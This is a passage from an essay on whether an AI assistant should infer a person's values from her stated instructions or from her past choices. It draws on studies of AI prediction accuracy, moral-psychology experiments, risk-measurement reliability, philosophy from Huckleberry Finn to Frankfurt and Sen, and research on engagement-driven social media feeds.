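Ellis and Huang looked for up to four inconsistencies of this sort in each person's choices. Among people who showed none, choices and instructions predicted about equally well. For each inconsistency, predictions from instructions were 4.1 percentage points less accurate, while predictions from choices were only 2.6 points less accurate. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with inconsistencies have more to explain. Someone who follows the theory only has to convey how much she dislikes risk. The woman who switched would also have to explain how she treats different probabilities, which she may never have noticed.

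Participants in Ellis and Huang's study were poor judges of which method suited them. They decided whether to give an AI their choices or their instruction. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% picked the better method, which is not significantly better than chance. Most had picked the one they expected to do at least as well as the other, but those expectations were often wrong. A developer would do better to set aside some of a user's past choices and check which source predicts them more accurately.

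Otherwise, whether words or choices win may depend on which AI model the person uses. Ellis and Huang also gave each model both sources at once. When the instruction and the choices led to different predictions, Claude followed the instruction 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. They attribute the difference to the companies' training methods, since Anthropic's method puts more emphasis on what users say they want. In terms of the noisy-choice model, Claude behaved as if it had a higher β for words.

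### Two hours of conversation

A couple of sentences is a very limited self-report. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024, revised November 2026) collected far more for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and their views on current issues and improvising follow-up questions.

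Participants also answered surveys, including the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. They then played five economic games for real money, including one in which a person decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

Claude Opus 5.5 answered on each participant's behalf, using different information about them each time. The researchers withheld the answers it was trying to predict. For the games, the table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual choice on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

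| Information about the participant | Survey answers predicted correctly | Average error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| None (the sample's most common answer or average choice) | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographics, such as age, race and gender | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| A paragraph the participant wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
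| The participant's own responses two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.21 |

A paragraph of self-description did not help predict people's survey answers, while an interview improved predictions by about ten points. Both are self-report, so how researchers ask can matter as much as whether they rely on words or choices. Ellis and Huang compared choices with something closer to the paragraph, and an interviewer might have helped their participants too.

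The interview did not have to be long, since Claude still got 67.1% of answers right from a random fifth of the transcript. It got 68.7% right from a bullet-point summary, so it relied mainly on what people said, not how they said it.

Some of what Claude predicted had little to do with values. For example, if a participant mentioned being a full-time student, Claude could infer that she probably had no supervisor at work. Interviews were most useful for questions about background, work, religion, class and well-being, while the other survey answers were more useful for questions about attitudes.

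Participants' own consistency, 79.5%, looks like a limit on how well anyone could predict them, but it is not. Suppose a woman is unsure about a question and says yes 80% of the time, more or less at random. Two of her answers will match with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Someone who always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time, which is more often than she agrees with herself. This could easily happen with questions like the contested kidney allocations, which people answered differently on different days.

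Dividing a model's accuracy by people's own consistency can also be misleading. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, note that an earlier version of Park's study reported 85% on this scale for predictions from interviews. But always giving the most common answer would score about 75% (59.3 divided by 79.5). Hullman and colleagues also warn that a model that matches people's responses on one task may not match them on another.

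In the games, neither the interviews nor the surveys reduced the error, and Claude's predictions were about as accurate as predicting the average choice for everyone. Claude overestimated how much participants would act like people who only want to earn as much as possible. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

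This might suggest that past choices would have succeeded where words failed, but Park and colleagues did not test that, because they never gave the model a participant's earlier choices in the games. The only hint comes from the repeat session. Predicting that each participant would do exactly what they had done two weeks before would give an average error of 0.21. However, this predicts a choice from the same choice in the same game, whereas Ellis and Huang's lotteries were mostly new. A fairer test would show the model how a participant played four of the games and ask it to predict the fifth.

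A model can have a low error without capturing how one person differs from another. Park and colleagues also trained a model on other participants' responses, and it reduced the error to 0.24 by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone.

### Imagined shocks and real ones

People may predict their own choices poorly because they have to imagine the situation. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each and told them they could spend it to protect another volunteer from painful electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, paying £1 prevented the shock, paying less made it milder, and paying nothing allowed the strongest one. The researchers would multiply any money left by up to ten and give it to the participant.

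Before starting, the participants met the volunteer and felt a mild shock themselves. They then watched the volunteer's hand on video as each shock arrived. In fact, the volunteer was working with the researchers, who had filmed the shocks beforehand.

The participants kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. Only 7% said they would keep any money, and the average was £1.53. The researchers also asked 88 people to predict the result, and 74% expected participants to do less harm when the shocks were real.

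Part of this difference may come from how the researchers asked. The readers had to say whether they would keep their £20 or spend it to stop the shocks. The others made 20 small decisions, and it may be easier to keep 60p at a time than to refuse outright to help someone.

FeldmanHall and colleagues then made the imaginary version more realistic in steps. One group read a fuller description, and another worked through the 20 rounds on a computer. A third met the volunteer, felt the sample shock and worked through the rounds, knowing that the money and the volunteer's shocks were imaginary. People kept more money as the version became more realistic, and the third group did not differ significantly from the people who had faced the real choice. That group had only 15 members, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the short description seems to have misled people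 largely because it left so much out.

Different people took part in each version, so the experiment does not show whether someone's answer predicts how generous they will be compared with others. If everyone kept £11 more than they said they would, a learner could correct for the difference and still use their answers to rank them by generosity.

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018) compared people's answers to imaginary dilemmas with what the same people did in a real one. Students at a Belgian university rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice someone in ten stories like the trolley case. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory with two cages of mice. An experimenter told each student that in 20 seconds a very painful but non-lethal shock would hit the cage with five mice, unless they pressed a button to send it to the cage with one. No mouse received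 a shock, but the students did not know this until afterwards.

The students' ratings did not predict whether they pressed the button, though they did predict some of what the students thought and felt about the decision. A separate group of 83 students, who only imagined the cages, were twice as likely as the first group to leave the single mouse alone.

However, a student can think it wrong to kill a man to save five others and still be willing to shock one mouse to spare five. The researchers also asked the first group how appropriate each sacrifice was, rather than what they would do. Because those students never answered a hypothetical question about the mice, the experiment does not show whether someone who says "I would press the button" is more likely to press it.

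Later experiments replaced the mice with people. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, participants chose between letting two people receive painful shocks and shocking a third person instead. This time, their responses to traditional imaginary dilemmas moderately predicted what they did. *Beyond Hypotheticals*, an earlier paper on this research, reports a similar result with 438 participants. So answers about imaginary cases can help predict how a person will act, but a learner should not expect them to match her actions closely.

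The contact principle, which readers applied to Frank and Evan, suggests that people would be more reluctant to harm someone up close. In the experiments with real shocks, physical closeness to the victim did not significantly affect people's choices, though the victims faced brief pain rather than death.

Each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third changed their decision the second time, mostly to share the harm more equally. A learner given only the first choice would have predicted that they would repeat it. Given both, it might have classified those who switched as inconsistent, when many were following a single idea of fairness. The researchers learned this by asking participants to explain their decisions.

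Even when a choice is real, its motive may be unclear. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticises researchers for treating action as a sign that a person judges by outcomes and inaction as a sign that she follows moral rules. A student who doesn't press the button may have refused on principle or frozen.

### When a real choice is a poor measure

When researchers repeat their tests, people's questionnaire answers tend to be more consistent than their choices. This consistency matters because if choices reveal something lasting about a person, she should make similar choices each time. Economists still often distrust what people say about themselves, because people have little at stake when they say it.

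For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) had 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin complete 39 measures of risk-taking. Questionnaires asked, for instance, whether people generally take risks or avoid them. In the behavioural tasks, most of which paid money, people chose between lotteries or decided how far to pump up a simulated balloon that might burst. A third set asked how often people did risky things, such as smoking and gambling.

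Six months later, 109 people took the tests again. The correlation between their two scores averaged 0.68 for questionnaires, 0.65 for reports of risky activities and 0.46 for behavioural tasks. Frey and colleagues also calculated an overall risk score, which reflected the questionnaires and reports but hardly any of the tasks. The correlation between people's first and second overall scores was 0.85. Scores on different tasks barely correlated with one another. For example, someone who pumped the balloon further than most was only slightly more likely to choose risky lotteries.

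In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people and found a wider gap. They estimated each measure's *reliability*, the share of the differences between people's scores not due to random error. Reliability averaged 0.61 for questionnaires, 0.60 for reported activities and 0.25 for behavioural tasks.

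Research on self-control shows the same pattern. In *A large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*, Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues (2017) retested 150 people on 37 tasks and 23 questionnaires after an average of 115 days, and found that the tasks were less reliable than the questionnaires. *Cognitive tasks, anatomical MRI, and functional MRI data*, a later paper from the same research group, reports that the questionnaires also predicted real-world outcomes better, and that people's scores on the tasks were only weakly related to their scores on the questionnaires.

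A task can record real behaviour and still be a poor measure of a person because it records so little of it. Suppose that people take a certain kind of gamble half the time on average, and that the standard deviation between people is 10 percentage points. A psychologist offers each person n gambles and notes the share they take. Luck adds a variance of about 0.24/n to these scores. If she repeats the test, the expected correlation between the two sets of scores is the variance between people divided by the total variance:

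0.1² / (0.1² + 0.24/n).

With 10 gambles, this is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.024), or 0.29. With 100 gambles, it is 0.81. The second figure is higher because the psychologist has seen more of people's choices, not because people are more consistent.

Most of the tasks in Bagaïni's data already had several rounds, so the number of gambles is not the only problem. Some tasks may push everyone towards the same behaviour. If the standard deviation between people fell to 5 percentage points, the expected correlation with 10 gambles would drop to 0.09. Tasks can also measure things other than appetite for risk, such as skill with numbers. Frey and colleagues think people may form a new preference for each task, depending on how it presents the options. They also suggest the payments may be too small for people to care about.

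A questionnaire can draw on far more of a person's life than a task can. A woman who says she takes risks may be thinking of her motorbike and the safe job she gave up. Frey and colleagues suggest that questionnaires give steadier results because people recall typical episodes like these. If so, her answer is partly a summary of her past choices, and a researcher who compares it with her behaviour in a task may be comparing many remembered choices with a dozen observed ones.

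People can describe themselves consistently and still be wrong, as when a man has always thought of himself as bolder than he is. Frey and colleagues cite research on impulsiveness in which descriptions by people who knew the participants had a correlation of about 0.5 with the participants' self-reports and about 0.1 with behavioural tasks. So self-reports reflect more than a person's private view of themselves, unless friends and relatives have come to share the same mistaken view. However, *The measurement of self-regulation in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study* points out that tasks have the advantage of depending less on how well people know themselves or how they want to appear.

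Better statistical methods can also make tasks more useful. Snijder et al. (2022) examined tasks that measure how well people control their thoughts and actions. The results looked unreliable under conventional calculations, but the researchers found good to excellent reliability in almost all the tasks when they used a more detailed statistical model of people's responses. A learner that models random variation properly might similarly learn more from a person's choices.

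But random variation does not seem to be the main reason questionnaires and tasks disagree. Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well different measures agreed. When Frey and colleagues corrected for measurement error, the gap between questionnaires and tasks remained. The two probably measure partly different things, such as how a person usually behaves and how she responds to one set-up.

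### What each test rewards

Ellis and Huang used choices between lotteries to predict choices between similar lotteries. A different target could have reversed their result. If Claude had instead tried to predict a second instruction that participants wrote a week later, the first instruction would presumably have helped more than the choices. That would not mean that words reveal people's attitudes to risk better than choices do. Park and colleagues recognise the advantage of predicting from the same kind of data in their own study, where they call using surveys to predict attitudes "like predicting like".

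Frey's evidence for questionnaires has this problem too. Reports of risky activities had an average correlation of 0.13 with questionnaires and 0.03 with behavioural tasks. But these reports were themselves answers to questions, and someone who plays down her drinking may also play down her appetite for risk.

A fairer test would predict something that resembles neither source. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* comes closer to this by predicting French students' behaviour and school outcomes. Questionnaires predicted these better than a behavioural task did, contrary to what researchers had expected. Questionnaires that teachers filled in about the students were the most accurate. Their answers are words, but they come from people who have watched many of the students' choices. The students all attended schools in low-income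 areas, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

Questions also need to be specific. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* found that a person's general attitude to risk is limited as a predictor of how often they take risks. A climber may be careful with her savings, so a learner that manages her money should ask about financial risk.

These studies suggest that a learner should prefer evidence that resembles the decision it has to make, though none of them settles the question for values in general. A frequent flyer's past bookings are a good guide to her next one, provided there are enough of them and her circumstances have not changed. A man choosing a care home for his mother has probably never made such a choice before, or only once, for his father. The learner will have to rely mainly on what he says, and it will probably learn more from interviewing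 him about detailed cases than from a paragraph he writes alone.

Any test of prediction also rewards a learner for predicting choices that people wish they hadn't made. A model trained on FeldmanHall's participants would correctly predict that the next participant will keep most of the money while a stranger receives shocks, but that doesn't establish whether an assistant acting for that participant should keep the money too.

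## When words and choices conflict, which shows what a person cares about?

Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant to turn down her brother whenever he asks for a loan, because he never pays her back. Over the past year she has lent him money seven times, usually saying it was the last time. Now he asks for €300. A learner that only had to predict her behavior would predict that she lends it to him, but an assistant with access to her bank account has to decide whether to send the money on her behalf.

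She may lend to her brother because she cares more about him than about the money, although she would never say so. Or she may lend because he wears her down, and resent it afterwards. Her payments and her instruction could be the same in both cases.

### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Philosophers who trust actions over words often cite an episode in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a boy from Missouri in the days of slavery, is rafting down the Mississippi with Jim, who has run away from his owner, Miss Watson. As they near the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck's conscience troubles him. Everyone he knows thinks that helping a slave escape is stealing, and Miss Watson has never done him any harm. He decides to turn Jim in and feels better at once. But as Huck paddles for the shore, Jim calls out that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. Then two men hunting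 for runaway slaves ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth but can't. He says the man is white, and despises himself for being weak.

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes Huck's failure to turn Jim in as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. He points out that Huck can give several arguments for turning Jim in and none against it, only the fact that he felt sick and the words wouldn't come. The dumbfounded students who condemned Julie and Mark had no reasons for their verdict either, but they agreed with it, whereas Huck thinks his own act is wrong.

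If someone had interviewed Huck about his values, he would have mentioned honesty and respect for property. Most readers would say the interviewer had missed the best thing about him.

Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, explains why Huck might deserve credit for an act he thinks is wrong. She argues that a person deserves credit for doing the right thing if she does it for the reasons that make it right. Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because a good reputation is profitable, does the right thing but earns no credit for it. Believing that an act is right isn't enough either. Arpaly imagines an extremist called Ron who would like to kill Tamara. He refrains only because she is Jewish, as he is, and he thinks it wrong to kill Jews but not other people. Ron wants to do the right thing and does it, but his reason has nothing to do with why killing Tamara would be wrong.

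Arpaly then argues that a person can act for the right reason without knowing that it is the right reason. While they travel together, Huck keeps noticing that Jim talks like him, knows what he knows and shares his superstitions. He begins to treat Jim as a person, and even apologises to him, to his own surprise. He never concludes that Jim is his equal. But if he can't hand Jim over because he has come to see him as a person, he is responding to what makes that wrong. Arpaly thinks such people are common, and cites a student who preaches selfishness but loses sleep helping his classmates. A reviewer of her book *Unprincipled Virtue* agrees, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that good people often don't clearly understand the reasons that drive them.

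Bennett's own reading is less flattering. He thinks Huck simply feels for his friend, and that a feeling is not a judgement about what anyone ought to do. Arpaly accepts that Huck would deserve no credit if he were moved by something like people's weakness for animals with big eyes. So they disagree about what moved him, and changing the case is one way to find out. If Huck was responding to Jim as a person, he should also hesitate to hand over a runaway he has never met. If he was only attached to Jim, or used to having him around, he might hand over a stranger without hesitating.

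The novel gives some support to Bennett. When Jim says that he will steal his own children out of slavery if he can't buy them, Huck is shocked on behalf of their owner, a man he doesn't know, and doesn't seem to consider the children. Arpaly could reply that Huck hasn't spent time with them. But a learner would need to know which reading was right, because they lead to different predictions about how Huck would treat the next runaway.

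A more general problem with using Huck as evidence is that readers side with his action because they agree with it. Arpaly also mentions people with liberal views who cross the road when they see someone of another race coming. Readers would probably say that such a person believes in equality and falls short of it, and few would say that crossing the road shows what she really cares about. If people credit words or actions depending on which they approve of, we can learn from these examples which values are good, but very little about which source reveals a person's values.

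A learner that follows choices would lend the brother the money. This policy would have worked well for Huck, and it works even when people can't explain themselves. Its main weakness is that it treats yielding to pressure as willingness, so it would also help a brother who bullies his sister into paying.

### Wanting not to want something

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants the drug, but he also wants not to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. When this addict takes the drug, he acts on a desire he would get rid of if he could. Another addict may be happy with his craving. Both men buy and take the same drug, so a learner that only watches them can hardly tell them apart, but it could learn the difference by asking. The second man's approval would count as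 *reflective endorsement* if he still gave it after thinking his habit over.

Huck is a problem for the view that second-order desires should always take priority. Like the unwilling addict, he has a desire he wishes he didn't have, in his case to protect Jim, and he gives in to it. An assistant that always supported his second-order desire would help him overcome his kindness. Frankfurt's critics have also asked why a desire should have more authority just because it is about another desire. Huck's wish to be a better citizen of Missouri came from the people around him, and he had never examined it.

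In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen criticized the habit of inferring people's values from their choices. Economists, he wrote, gave each person a single ranking of options and expected it to represent her interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done, and her actual choices (passage reproduced in Philosophy, et cetera's *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). Sen wrote that a person who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

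Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If a man feels ill because he knows someone is being tortured, that is sympathy, and helping to stop the torture will make him feel better. If knowing about it doesn't make him feel worse, but he thinks torture is wrong and is ready to act against it, he has a commitment. People who act on a commitment may choose what makes them worse off, so a learner that assumed everyone chooses what is best for themselves would misinterpret their choices, even if it predicted every one correctly.

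To represent such conflicts, Sen proposed ranking a person's preference rankings. A smoker may act on a ranking that puts a cigarette above her health, yet think it would be better to live by the reverse ranking. A learner can record both her behaviour and this judgement without averaging them. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains that the economist John Harsanyi had already given each person two rankings, one for ethical and one for personal preferences, but had provided no way to choose between them when they conflicted. A ranking of rankings at least records which one the person thinks she should follow.

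A learner would find out what a smoker thinks of her habit mostly from what she says, though some of her choices also reveal it. If she gives her cigarettes to a friend in the morning and begs for one back at night, only the first choice expresses what she thinks of smoking.

Other economists have tried to say when choices are likely to mislead. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences from *normative preferences*, which represent a person's actual interests. They name five conditions that make the two more likely to differ:

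- The person chose passively. Healthcare Economist's *Revealed preferences* (2008) gives the example of a worker whose employer enrols her in a pension plan by default.
- The choice was complex.
- She had little experience of such choices.
- Someone was marketing one of the options to her.
- The costs and benefits came at different times, as they do with saving.

Beshears and colleagues suggest six methods for finding normative preferences, and asking people what they want is only one of them. The others rely on choices, but selectively. An economist can fit a model that allows for particular biases, or require people to decide without a default. She can also look at what people choose after a lot of practice, what they choose on average, or what well-informed people choose. So when a person's words conflict with a choice, a learner should check whether the person made that choice under poor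 conditions, and whether their other choices agree with their words.

The brother's requests meet at least one of these conditions, because the woman feels the pressure to pay now and the loss of the money later. A learner that follows her statement would refuse him. The main weakness of this policy is that she may have given the instruction in a moment of annoyance, without thinking of the reasons, such as an eviction notice, that persuade her when he asks.

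### A bowl of crisps

Social media companies face this conflict on a huge scale, because they mostly decide what to show people by predicting what those people will click on, watch or share. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a party host whose guest finishes a bowl of crisps without meaning to. The host wants only to please her, so he refills the bowl, although she may have been hoping he would take it away.

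In this model, each user has an impulsive mind and a thoughtful one. If a post appeals to the impulsive mind, the user goes on to the next post without deciding to. Otherwise the thoughtful mind decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to visit the platform, knowing how the impulsive mind behaves.

A simple case shows what this does to the company's data. Suppose each post takes a minute, and she values a minute spent elsewhere at 1. A post is worth 1.5 to her until she has had enough, which happens after n posts on average, and nothing after that. Let p be the probability that a post draws her into the next one. Once she has had enough, she will see p/(1 − p) further posts on average before she gets a chance to leave. The net value of a visit is therefore

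1.5n − (n + p/(1 − p)) = 0.5n − p/(1 − p).

| Feed | n | p | Posts seen per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Harder to put down | 10 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| More worthwhile | 13 | 0.5 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Hardest to put down | 10 | 0.9 | 19 | −4 |

The second and third feeds both raise her visits from 11 posts to 14. One makes her worse off than before and the other makes her better off, but the company can't tell which is which from the length of her visits. If it keeps changing the feed in the wrong direction, her visits will get longer until they are no longer worth making, and she will delete her account when her engagement is at its highest.

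Kleinberg and his colleagues still think platforms can use behaviour as a guide in some cases. A host can safely refill a bowl of salad when guests empty it, and automatically playing the next video does little harm if the videos are worth watching. They suggest that a company use other data, even in small amounts, to learn which of its content is more like crisps than salad. But they assume from the start that the thoughtful mind's preferences are the person's real ones, which may be wrong in a case like Huck's, whose thoughtful mind wanted to turn Jim in.

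### Twitter's feed and the tweets people asked for

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the two kinds of preference differ on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

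The table compares the algorithm's tweets with the latest tweets, in standard deviations. Researchers usually consider a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | 0.47 higher |
| Anger expressed in the tweet (political tweets only) | 0.75 higher |
| Hostility towards the other political side | 0.24 higher |
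| The reader's opinion of the other side after reading | 0.17 lower |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | 0.06 higher |
| Wanting to see tweets like this (political tweets only) | 0.18 lower |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so judged by their behaviour, they preferred it. When asked, they also preferred it very slightly overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. Their behaviour and their answers therefore conflicted mainly over politics, where the algorithm favoured angry tweets.

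Milli and colleagues also worked out what a feed based on stated preferences would have looked like. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring ones. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ones the algorithm had picked.

However, this feed removed hostility selectively. It contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the other side as before. People who say they want less hostility may partly mean that they want less of it aimed at them. Earlier researchers found that ranking by stated preference on Facebook showed people *less* from their own group, but those researchers defined groups by race or religion. People may still want to favour their own political side when they stop to think.

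Nobody used the stated-preference feed, so the study can't show whether people would have been happier with it after a month. The algorithm had already selected about half of the tweets available for that feed. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and some may have said they didn't want angry tweets because that seemed the respectable answer.

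A later, longer experiment compared three feeds: one that maximised engagement, one that showed the latest posts first, and one that reduced the influence of extreme users and people who post constantly (Northwestern University, 2026). The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed exposed people to less toxic content without reducing their enjoyment. The researchers designed this feed without asking each user what to show, so the experiment did not test stated preferences. But it suggests that people don't need the toxic posts they engage with in order to enjoy a platform.

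Companies can also combine what users say with what they do. Milli and colleagues report that experts from seven large platforms agreed that adding survey answers to a ranking algorithm can make users more likely to stay. But people click far more often than they answer surveys, so the algorithm has much more behaviour than survey data to learn from.

### Revising a principle

Some philosophers think neither a person's principles nor her verdicts should always take priority. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a process in which she compares the two and changes whichever she is less willing to keep, until they fit together. He called the result *reflective equilibrium*.

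Huck could have tried this on the raft. He accepted the principle that nobody should help take what belongs to someone else, and he believed that Jim belonged to Miss Watson. Together these imply that he should not help Jim escape, but he could not turn Jim in. He could have resolved the conflict in several ways.

1. He could give up the verdict and hand Jim over. He had tried to do this.
2. He could make an exception when taking something would help a friend. This protects Jim, but it would also allow Huck to help a friend steal Miss Watson's silver.
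3. He could make an exception only when the "property" is itself a friend. The silver is then safe, but so is the claim of the man who owns Jim's children. If Huck met the children and found that he couldn't send them back either, this exception would be too narrow.
4. He could deny that one person can belong to another. The principle against stealing then still protects the silver but no longer applies to Jim or his children.

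The fourth option fits all three cases and doesn't need a special exception for friends. Bennett notes that Huck never comes close to it. Because Huck can't imagine any morality but the one he grew up with, he decides to give up on morality and do whatever comes handiest. Bennett thinks this is a loss even though Huck's feelings are kind, because good principles can guide people when their feelings fail.

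Bennett thinks people should sometimes act against their feelings. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of a doctor, for example, should not act on her wish to keep the doctor away. But he also thinks people should let their feelings lead them to reconsider their principles. His example is Wilfred Owen, who began the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier. After seeing men die in it, Owen could no longer accept that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country.

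Bennett's essay also contains a warning about this method, although he doesn't name it. A person can reach an equilibrium by suppressing the reactions that should have changed her mind. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards believed that God justly condemns many people to eternal torture, and that the saints in heaven would feel no pity for them and would rejoice at the sight. His principles and feelings apparently fitted together very well, because he had adjusted his feelings to match his principles.

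An assistant could help someone revise her principles by showing her the pattern in her choices and asking about it. Suppose the sister's seven loans were all for rent or for her brother's children, and she twice refused him money for a holiday. The assistant could point this out and ask whether she wants it to refuse every request or only some. She may say she was thinking of the holidays, and of course it should help with the rent. A language model can probably describe such a pattern well, since in the study of lottery choices, Claude's descriptions predicted people almost as accurately as the choices themselves did.

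The main weakness of this policy is that her answer is another self-report. If someone had asked Huck in the canoe, he would have said that Jim should go back to Miss Watson. The question can also change what it is meant to measure. She may keep making the loans to live up to the description if the assistant presents them as a sign of generosity, or stop if it calls them a failure to stick to her rule. The assistant should describe the loans neutrally, and ask when her brother isn't waiting for a reply.

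### Being unsure of one's own values

People say things like "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I hated it". Wentworth and Lorell argue in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* that we should take such remarks literally. On their view, a person's beliefs about her own values can be wrong, like her beliefs about anything else. Her words and choices are both only rough guides to those values. She learns what she values partly from how things feel when she tries them.

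In one example, a diner tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys it. He feels disgusted when someone tells him that he is eating ant larvae. Later he reflects that any insect in his mouth disgusts him, so the feeling is weak evidence that he has anything against this dish in particular.

Suppose, for example, that he starts 50% sure that the dish conflicts with his values. If it does, he will feel disgust 90% of the time. If people felt disgust only 10% of the time when nothing they valued was at stake, then his disgust would make him 90% sure. But if he knows that insects would disgust him 90% of the time whether or not the dish conflicts with his values, he should stay at 50%.

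After saving Jim, Huck asked himself whether he would have felt better if he had turned Jim in, and decided that he would have felt just as bad. If so, his guilt was no evidence about which act was wrong. Huck concluded that there was no point in learning to do right, but he could instead have decided that his guilt was a poor guide in this case and looked for a better one.

This view is attractive because a learner doesn't have to choose between words and choices. The learner can treat both as evidence about something that neither fully reveals, and keep several possibilities open. But it still has to decide which causes of those words and choices to discount. The diner might reply that his dislike of eating insects is one of his values, not a distortion of them, and no amount of evidence about how his disgust works would prove him wrong.

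Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make. A learner that combines choices with words and feelings still needs assumptions about when each of them is misleading. People are good at judging this in familiar situations. They know not to fully trust a politician's stated values during a debate, or to infer from someone's screams at a horror film that she wishes she had stayed at home. But nobody has turned this judgement into a complete set of rules, and it may fail in unfamiliar situations, where words, choices and feelings that usually agree could all conflict.

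A person's principles and actions can also agree while his feelings conflict with both. Bennett gives the example of Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler thought murdering the Jews was a duty, and he carried it out. But he told his generals that it was hard to do this and remain decent, and called it a great burden. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to a division in his mind. Bennett concludes that Himmler still had sympathies and overrode them. A learner that compared only his principles and his orders would have missed this conflict, even though he had spoken about it himself.

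### Are preferences the right target?

All the policies so far have the assistant find out what someone prefers and then provide it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject this aim. They argue that people form preferences from their values and reasons, and that a preference leaves out most of what they care about. A preference for one care home over another, for example, doesn't include the idea of dignity that led to it. They also argue that a person may have no exact rate at which she would trade one value for another, so a formula that gives every option a single score assumes a rate that may not exist. Her preferences may also change with time and context.

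Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow the standards that suit its role, as a good human assistant would. A good assistant wouldn't secretly overrule the woman's instruction because she has broken it before, or turn the brother away without telling her that his rent was due. The assistant can decide this without knowing whether she lends out of love or weakness.

This works best where people already agree on what a role requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, but people could disagree about how far an assistant should go in protecting someone from her own habits. Even a very good assistant can't do most of the job without knowing what she cares about. For example, he can't work out from professional standards which care home would suit her father.

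Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a similar case against revealed preferences in *Full-Stack Alignment*. If someone puts her career before her relationships, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from other people. A preference ranking can also reflect addictions, impulse purchases and passing fads. Economists have suggested ways to correct for these, such as ignoring choices people make while addicted or badly informed. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone still has to decide what counts as an addiction or as enough information, and can't work that out from the ranking.

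They are equally critical of writing values down as ordinary text, because a machine then has no way to tell a value from a slogan. They call for "thick models of value", which would represent what a value consists of and how it supports other values. An assistant with such a model might learn that a user who asks about health means vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. The cards from Klingefjord's interviews, which list what a person pays attention to, are an early version of such a model.

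Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical and that few people have built anything with it. It also has a version of the problem they identify in preferences. They want a model to pick out what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility. A hermit's love of silence or a collector's devotion to beetles might not pass that test, although either could shape a whole life. Tacit values are especially at risk of being left out, because the people who hold them can't argue for them.

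### If the preference did not exist before the question

Everyone so far assumes that the woman already cares about something and that the problem is to find out what. Many psychologists doubt that preferences generally work this way. In the early 1970s Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. A modern version might offer a 90% chance of €10 and a 20% chance of €45. Many people choose the first bet but, when asked to price each one, value the second more highly. Slovic argued that people work out their answer when someone asks, and that a question about price makes them think more about the size of the prize.

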